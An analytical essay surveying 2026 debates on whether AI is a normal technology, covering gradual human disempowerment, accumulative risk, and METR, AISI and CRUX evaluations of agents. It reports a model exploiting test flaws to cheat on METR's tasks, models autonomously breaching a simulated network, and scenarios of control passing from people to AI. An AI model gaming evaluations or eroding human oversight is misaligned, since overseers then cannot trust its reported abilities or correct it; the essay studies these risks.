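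The third row is awkward because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously now while staying ready to change course, and some of these policies can't be reversed. A government with too many regulators can merge them again, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor are also relying on one forecast.

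Some supporters of resilience don't share Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 386 experts for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026). Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in society within ten years, and most wanted institutions to take the lead in building resilience. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the task to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. On that comparison, building resilience doesn't rule out restricting developers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to tight restrictions mainly because they think the drawbacks are too great and the restrictions won't last.

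### What the authors have changed since 2025

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that powerful technologies usually have unforeseen social effects, and that AI already had some. They noted that AI companions had surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation many had predicted had not appeared. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. The word still draws objections, and not only from people who expect superintelligence. Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

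The guide summarized the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain runs from AI capability to social impact, and that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People can therefore intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor said this would hold even with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because many limits on AI are outside the system. But they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

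By July 2026 that admission had become part of the main argument. In his keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This position is more careful than the guide's but also weaker, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario depends on that kind of feedback loop.

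In November the two authors and Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, or STABL. Its founding statement, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, has four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will.
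3. Existing institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

The founders disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed. In medicine, for example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know how to make trials faster, such as by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Their first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, though their early tests suggest that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them, but it now looks very much like one.

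### Vinsel on ordinary adoption

The historian Lee Vinsel reached a similar conclusion from sociological research on how people adopt new tools. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, he describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people then learn. Early adopters show what a tool can do. Others try it and keep it only if it works for them, and most people wait until its use is obvious and its price has fallen. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they ultimately trust their own experience more.

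Vinsel thinks generative AI has followed this pattern so closely that its adoption is "boring even," though he says historians already know that the tools help with research.

Vinsel's account best fits people who choose tools for themselves. When managers force a tool on their staff, he notes, the managers are the real adopters. This exception is likely to matter more for agents than for chatbots. A historian who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but a clerk whose employer has given the filing to an agent has no such choice. A few thousand executives could then decide for millions of people, and they might do so quickly. But executives will still need to find that an agent works to keep using it, so the slow process of trial and learning that Vinsel describes would remain.

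### Could agents do the remaining work themselves?

The four-stage argument assumes that people have to adapt each product, train the staff and rewrite the procedures. An AI agent could do some of this work, such as writing the software that connects a new system to an old one or preparing paperwork for the regulator. A new company built around agents from the start wouldn't have to change anyone's habits, and could take customers from firms that were slower to change.

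Under the formula above, the possible speedup depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. If AI can do 95% of it, infinitely fast AI speeds up the whole by at most a factor of 20. At 99% the limit is a factor of 100, and at 100% there is no limit. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes this point about whole economies, where automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura argues that the entire dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability, including managing other AIs. Theahura has yet to hear a reason why it won't, and points out that companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train models on the recordings.

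Kapoor and Narayanan reply that ability alone doesn't decide who does a job. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. "We shouldn't and we won't," they write, however capable the systems become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny that artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy without people.

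The reply is convincing for drug trials, where the law is strict and the public cares. It is less convincing for accounting, advertising or software, where few laws require a human. A rule also limits AI only as long as people keep it, and competition could push them to drop it, for the same reason that no firm in Acemoglu's bargaining example wants to be the first to give up its agent. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" outside the system. By adding "and should be", they treat slow change as partly something that people have to bring about.

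Critics also dispute the claim that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, cites chess, where a person working with a computer could once beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critique, the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. In response, the critique cites protein structures and mathematical proofs, where AI has outdone people at work that doesn't depend mainly on speed.

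The critique is probably right about AI's ability, but these examples are weaker evidence about diffusion. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, without the staff retraining that a hospital would need to adopt a new tool. Mathematics has almost no later stages of adoption, so it is unsurprising that AI changed it early.

### Slow institutions are also slow to defend

A more damaging objection rests on the argument's own main premise, that adoption is slow. If hospitals and governments take many years to adopt useful AI, they will presumably also take many years to adopt defences against harmful AI, while attackers face no such delay.

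In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but not their view of risk. Thompson agrees that technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, displace some jobs, and go through a chaotic early period before regulation catches up. He considers AI abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case on safety therefore rests instead on the claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

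Their evidence comes from computer security. For years, freely available programs called fuzzers have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Criminals could use them too, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. The two authors admit that earlier shifts were painful, and that fifteen-year-olds once knocked leading websites offline. They also say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at real risk now.

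The precedent is encouraging for large software companies but much less so for a rural hospital, which may run old machines and have nobody to install the fix. Finding a flaw faster helps a defender only if someone repairs it, and the repair goes through the slow process that the rest of the theory describes.

They answer that restricting AI wouldn't provide enough time either. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by at most a few months, so keeping the best ones from the public delays an attack only by about that long. They accept that this delay has some value, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders a head start. But they want a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention, which has three features: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's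 plan to let the government block models that fail safety tests has the first two features. It would not have the third if Congress passed it as an ordinary law, so he and they disagree less than the word "extraordinary" suggests.

### What gradualists would do early

Expecting change to take decades might seem like a reason to wait. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, include the reassuring line "We have work to do but we're on track." According to a legal review in Jotwell, Narayanan and his co-author mean that safety laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature now because they would aim at the wrong targets.

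Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to start soon on measures that don't depend on knowing what the most advanced AI will look like. Their May essay calls for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, goes further, arguing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience should be a core part of how countries compete in AI.

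This work has to begin early because it is slow. Governments have to pass budgets and agencies have to cooperate, and the two authors acknowledge that the American federal government is bad at this. They add that it had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support. If defenders get only a few months' warning of a dangerous new ability, they have to finish most of their preparation before the warning comes.

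The gradual view differs from the turning-point claim mainly on reversibility, because it spreads the important choices over decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception that somewhat resembles the turning-point view. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may have to adopt harsher and less effective controls later. A government that does nothing for the next few years would then have fewer good options, even if AI advanced no faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

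## The case that control is lost through many small steps

Slow change is reassuring only if people keep the power to correct mistakes. In *Position*, a paper for a major machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose that power. They call the danger gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society by handing work and decisions to AI in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Each step may look sensible when it happens. If the loss became permanent, they would count it as an existential catastrophe, although people might "remain numerous and materially prosperous" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

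### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them. Some control is explicit, as when citizens vote and customers choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because institutions need people to function. Even under unkind rulers, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens in work, and human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and the implicit control weakens. Oil states are a rough precedent, since political scientists often argue that a government with oil revenue can neglect citizens whose taxes it doesn't need.

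People lose their part in economic decisions along with their wages. This could start before AI agents can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team may win a contract because it works faster, even if its output reflects human values less well. Customers who lose their income also lose most of their say over what companies make.

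People could lose control of their culture too, even though they choose what they watch and read. Until now, a way of life that stopped its followers from working tended to die out with them. But when AI does the work, an ideology that harms people can spread without making its society poorer. AI systems that produce most stories and arguments could also exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

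A state that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with machines needs neither workers nor soldiers. Politicians might still pass the laws, while AI systems advise them on what to pass, write the text and interpret it. The bureaucracy could be very efficient and still leave citizens no effective way to influence it. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI play the main part in deciding humanity's future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), following earlier work by Bales, distinguishes this from two other possibilities: that AI dominates people, or that it deprives them of the power to get what they want.

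Losing human control in one area speeds up its loss in others. Workers who are no longer needed can't threaten to strike, so ministers pay more attention to AI companies. Those companies can fund media that portray human judgement as slow and unreliable. Voters who accept that message object less when the next ministry automates, which puts more people out of work.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much this coupling matters. Let $L$ be the share of their influence that people have lost, and assume that it is the same in all three areas. Automation alone removes two percentage points a year, and the losses in the other two areas add a tenth of their average level:

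$$L_{t+1} = L_t + 0.02 + 0.1\,L_t$$

With the last term, the coupling, people lose all their influence in the nineteenth year instead of after fifty years. But after five years the loss is about 12% with the coupling and 10% without it, and nobody can measure influence precisely enough to notice the difference.

### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose economic and political power but doubts that the owners of AI would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and well-aligned AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems kept for themselves. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. The critique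 guesses that disempowerment of *everyone*, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for one simple story in which each step is plausible and AI systems, rather than shareholders or dictators, end up in power.

Concentrated power is probably the likelier result, as the critique argues. But ownership protects owners only while a state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, whereas a person living entirely on investments depends on courts and police. Britain's tax office still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in what it does. The owner of a largely automated company could similarly own it in name but have little control over it. Even if thirty people did keep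 control of a country, it would have lost its self-government, though humanity as a whole would not have been disempowered.

The critique contains two further objections. The first is that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The second is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond with the help of better AI once it appears, so most of the work can wait. This second objection depends on whether anyone would notice the problem while it was still easy to fix.

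### An office that stops deciding

A hypothetical public agency has 400 caseworkers who decide 200,000 benefit claims a year. It starts by letting an AI system draft each decision, which a caseworker checks and signs. Each caseworker can now handle twice as many claims, so the agency leaves posts empty when people retire. Later it lets the system decide claims and keeps a small staff for appeals. Finally the system reviews the appeals too, and a few managers read monthly reports, though the minister has remained legally responsible throughout.

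| What the agency hands over | Caseworkers left | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 200 | Hiring 200 people, with experienced colleagues to train them |
| Decisions | 40 | Hiring 360 people, with few colleagues to train them |
| Review of appeals | 0 | Rebuilding the office from nothing while claims keep arriving |

Just before the second handover, the agency could still have refused it easily. Two hundred people knew the rules and made decisions every day, and the agency had already saved the cost of half its posts. But the case for refusing was also weakest then, because the drafts were good and the backlog had gone. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same sequence in a speculative future. Human deliberation begins to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more, people lose the skill, and eventually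 they can't contest the results.

The second handover can also happen without anyone approving it. Suppose caseworkers altered one draft in ten during the first year and one in two hundred during the third. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading the drafts, a risk Kapoor and Narayanan warned of with human approval generally. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that only gives advice gains power to act as people stop habitually questioning its answers. A safety check at launch therefore doesn't measure the power the system gains later. The agency could put deliberate errors into a sample of drafts and count how many the staff caught. This test would cost very little, but someone would have to order it when nothing seemed wrong.

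The agency also doesn't fully control how many caseworkers it needs if it refuses the second handover. If claimants start using AI agents to apply and the number of claims triples, the office needs 600 caseworkers even with AI drafts. A manager who refused the handover on principle might then have to accept it to clear the queue.

Dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines as losing meaningful influence and lastingly having no realistic way to restore it. A parliament could pay to rebuild this office with experienced staff borrowed from other regions, but if every region had made the same handovers, there would be nobody to borrow. Each agency's choice was reversible while the others still employed caseworkers, and no agency had to consider what would happen if all of them stopped.

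### When moderate harms meet a shock

Disempowerment of this sort leaves society running, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that ends in collapse. In this accumulative account, many less severe harms weaken society's resilience until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual view, which she illustrates with the philosopher Toby Ord's statement that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

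Her illustration is set in 2040 and called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have made public argument almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, which makes it hard to restore order, and governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

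The attack is sudden, but preventing it was not the only way to avoid the collapse. A society with reliable news and fewer unemployed people might have survived the same blackouts. The decisive choices would be the many earlier ones that made society fragile. Most of them probably looked like ordinary disputes about privacy or jobs. For this reason Kasirzadeh objects to separating the "ethical" risks of AI from the existential ones. Her account also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on resilience, because AI may be reducing resilience while governments try to build it.

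The claim that recovery would be impossible is the least convincing part of the argument. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why harm would spread quickly but not why recovery would fail, and the world economy was growing again the year after the pandemic began. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to locate the dangerous thresholds and to calculate how smaller risks combine. Meanwhile, she wants a network of regulators who share data across sectors, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

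### Where is the resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas societies also contain negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that limits it. Because the accounts leave this out, the people in them become onlookers to their own decline. He calls the accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that they assume technology advances by its own momentum and society merely adapts.

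Jedlička's main evidence is that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised revolt. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike against its development. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

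He also doubts that decline would be uniform. The European Union has strong worker protections, and China's government can slow deployment by order, so the same technology would affect them differently. Some people might grow attached to AI companions and defend them politically. Others might experience psychological reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that feels under threat, and turn against AI that seemed to manage their lives.

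Jedlička somewhat overstates the charge against Kasirzadeh. The line for accumulating risk in her diagram zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and people do protest in her scenario. But their protests deepen the crisis, and when citizens resist surveillance, governments expand it. So Jedlička is right that resistance doesn't protect anyone there. He reports that Kulveit and his co-authors briefly consider revolution, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. He treats this as a gap in their account, but it is also a serious answer to his objection, and he doesn't explain why it's wrong.

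His historical examples are inconclusive. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People also organise most readily against harms they can see, such as layoffs. When a benefits office changes how it reviews appeals, they have no such visible target. Resistance could therefore be strong in the labour market and nearly absent where decisions are passing from people to AI.

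The toy calculation can include resistance that grows with the loss. If people win back an amount equal to 5% of $L$ each year, they still lose everything, but in the twenty-sixth year instead of the nineteenth. If they win back 15%, which is more than the coupling takes away, the loss never exceeds 40%. To refute the gradual scenarios, it is therefore not enough to show that people will resist. Their resistance has to be stronger than the feedback between the economy, culture and the state, and neither side has estimates of how strong either is.

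Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh seems to have replied to the critique directly. Discussing a different argument in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit rejects "complete technological determinism" because it denies agency. He thinks humanity could become coordinated enough to choose which technologies it develops. He evidently doesn't regard disempowerment as inevitable, but his scenario may still give resistance too little weight.

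### When expectation is the cause

Jedlička adds that the sharpest break may come before a technological singularity, such as an intelligence explosion. In most accounts, the technological singularity comes first and transforms society. He proposes that the expectation of one could first cause a "social singularity", a break in social life. To qualify, people's response to that expectation has to be powerful enough to redirect how they develop, deploy or govern AI, which rules out ordinary protest and slow regulation.

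In a bank run, a sound bank fails because customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI could be self-fulfilling in a similar way if two governments, each convinced that the other was close to superintelligence, cut safety testing to get there first. Such beliefs could also be self-defeating if a public that expected superintelligence within three years elected a government that banned the largest training runs, delaying superintelligence beyond that date. Jedlička (2025) had already argued, in the abstract for the October talk *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, that forecasters underestimate the chance of slowdown, stasis or even reversal.

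The idea is plausible but hard to test, because Jedlička gives no measure of how large a response must be to count. He also doesn't predict who would win. Authorities might suppress an uprising and entrench the existing order for decades, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His argument also implies that when people such as Amodei and Bengio tell legislators that the next few years are decisive, their warnings may help bring about a turning point, whether or not the technology arrives on schedule.

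### A long decisive period

The gradual scenarios fit all four parts of the turning-point claim: large effects, several possible outcomes, choices that matter and a result that is hard to reverse. But they conflict with its timing. If the choices that matter are spread over thirty years of staffing plans, software contracts and appeals procedures, no short period has the unusual influence that defines a critical juncture. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that "we are approaching a point" where key decisions could pass from people to machines. If control is lost gradually, there may be no such point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk involving many AI systems and no single defining event. The people who bring AI into workplaces and public services would then have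 to do much of the work of managing that risk, along with the companies that build it.

People might also recognise the decisive years only afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. In the toy calculation, a society heading for a total loss of influence has lost about 12% after five years, while one whose losses will level off at 40% has lost about 9%. Someone living in either would have little reason to think that anything had been decided. Acting earlier would still be easier, as it was in the benefits office, so the lack of a deadline is a poor reason to wait.

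## How fast autonomous AI is spreading and how fast institutions adjust

How much time people have to act depends on how quickly AI agents gain abilities, how quickly people put them to work, and how quickly organisations and laws respond. People who expect a turning point tend to cite test results, while gradualists cite what happens in offices and hospitals. Both can be right, because in 2026 AI went from failure to complete success on some tests within months, while the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed flat.

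### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of agents' ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run by itself. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

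METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that $h$ is 12 hours and, purely for illustration, that $\beta$ is 1. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended would probably care more about the seven minutes than the twelve hours.

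Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Any later value is therefore closer to a lower bound than a measurement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

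The growth rate of AI time horizons is known more precisely than their length. From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before the November update. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's best human testers worked on the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This possible bias hasn't been tested.

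METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. Little more than three months later, it had to post the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR, an institution with a small staff and no legislature to persuade, is itself struggling to keep up.

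Cheating by agents has also started to make their abilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Counting those runs as successes would inflate the estimated time horizon, while counting them all as failures could understate the model's abilities.

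### Eight months between two simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

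The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research. The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability.

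Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption, so a result like this could matter quickly. But the test doesn't show how often such an attack would work against alert defenders, which a hospital would need to know.

### Two rejected papers

CRUX, or Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, tests agents on messier work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes CRUX's first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent lost track of where some credentials were stored.

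The second experiment was much harder. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for running experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work more closely than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

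Both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both cases they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and stopped with more than half the model budget unspent, although they had been told to use it. None of the dozens of AI-written reviews they obtained of their drafts recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

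Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the authors, and their public forecasts look more accurate if agents struggle with research. Still, bias doesn't explain why the papers broke the conference's length limits or why the agents' own automated reviewers kept rejecting them.

The age of the models matters more. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Newer models have since produced major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted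 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

These results make it hard to believe that agents in general lack creativity, one of the failings CRUX reported. They are less relevant to its finding about judgement, because a proof is right or wrong, software can often check it, and in these cases mathematicians had already picked the question. The CRUX agents had to decide what evidence would answer a vague question, and when to abandon a plan. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

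METR's November tests included some vaguer tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Yet the same report describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The gap in judgement seems to be real but closing, so the August result may soon be out of date.

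### Nearly half of a morning's work

Company data offer a check on all these tests, because employees give agents whatever work they have. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. Agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

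Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's plot. He used models' scores on other benchmarks to estimate METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate. These were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real internal work, which is about twelve minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. Both OpenAI figures can hold for the same agent if its success depends only loosely on task length, so that it completes nearly half of the longer tasks but often fails at short ones.

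Naam's ratios compare an estimate with a measurement, and some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible for anyone. But METR would agree with much of the criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success, which most jobs lack. Its human testers are also new to each problem, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

However, an agent can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR also studied Anthropic's internal progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse's software feedback loop would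 begin this way. But a single doubling of the rate doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, and Anthropic made METR redact important parts of the evidence.

### Capable, but on which attempts?

Two agents that each succeed half the time can differ enormously in usefulness. One always succeeds on the same half of its tasks, so a manager can learn which work to give it. The other is a coin toss every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, capture the difference with a consistency score,

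$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts at task $t$. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five at every task scores only 0.36. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between the extremes: on tasks near its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

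Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from mid-2026. They tested the models on research-assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk, running every task five times. Across two years of releases, accuracy rose a lot but reliability rose only a little. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways to attempt a task.

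Models' average stated confidence now matches their accuracy more closely, but this isn't enough to make delegation safe. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example lets an agent decide all 200,000 claims a year, and it gets 99% right and 2,000 wrong. If the agent reports low confidence mostly on those 2,000 claims, the forty remaining caseworkers can find them. If it reports 99% confidence on every claim, its average confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but the caseworkers can't tell which claims to check. Models got better at telling their good answers from their bad ones on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

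Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a worker. Programmers can review and test code before using it, which helps explain why they adopted AI so early. The study tested models that predate GPT-6, so its results may understate current reliability. It also left out hostile users, so its test conditions were easier than those in the real world.

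### What the surveys of use can show

Many American businesses and employees use AI, but surveys show that few employees use it every day. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that in the third quarter 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

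The two figures are compatible because one counts businesses and the other counts workers. A bank with 50,000 staff and a florist with two each count as one business, and employees can use a chatbot even if their company hasn't adopted AI. Neither figure measures how much work AI does. Gallup's 53% includes both workers who use a chatbot twice a year and workers who supervise AI agents all day.

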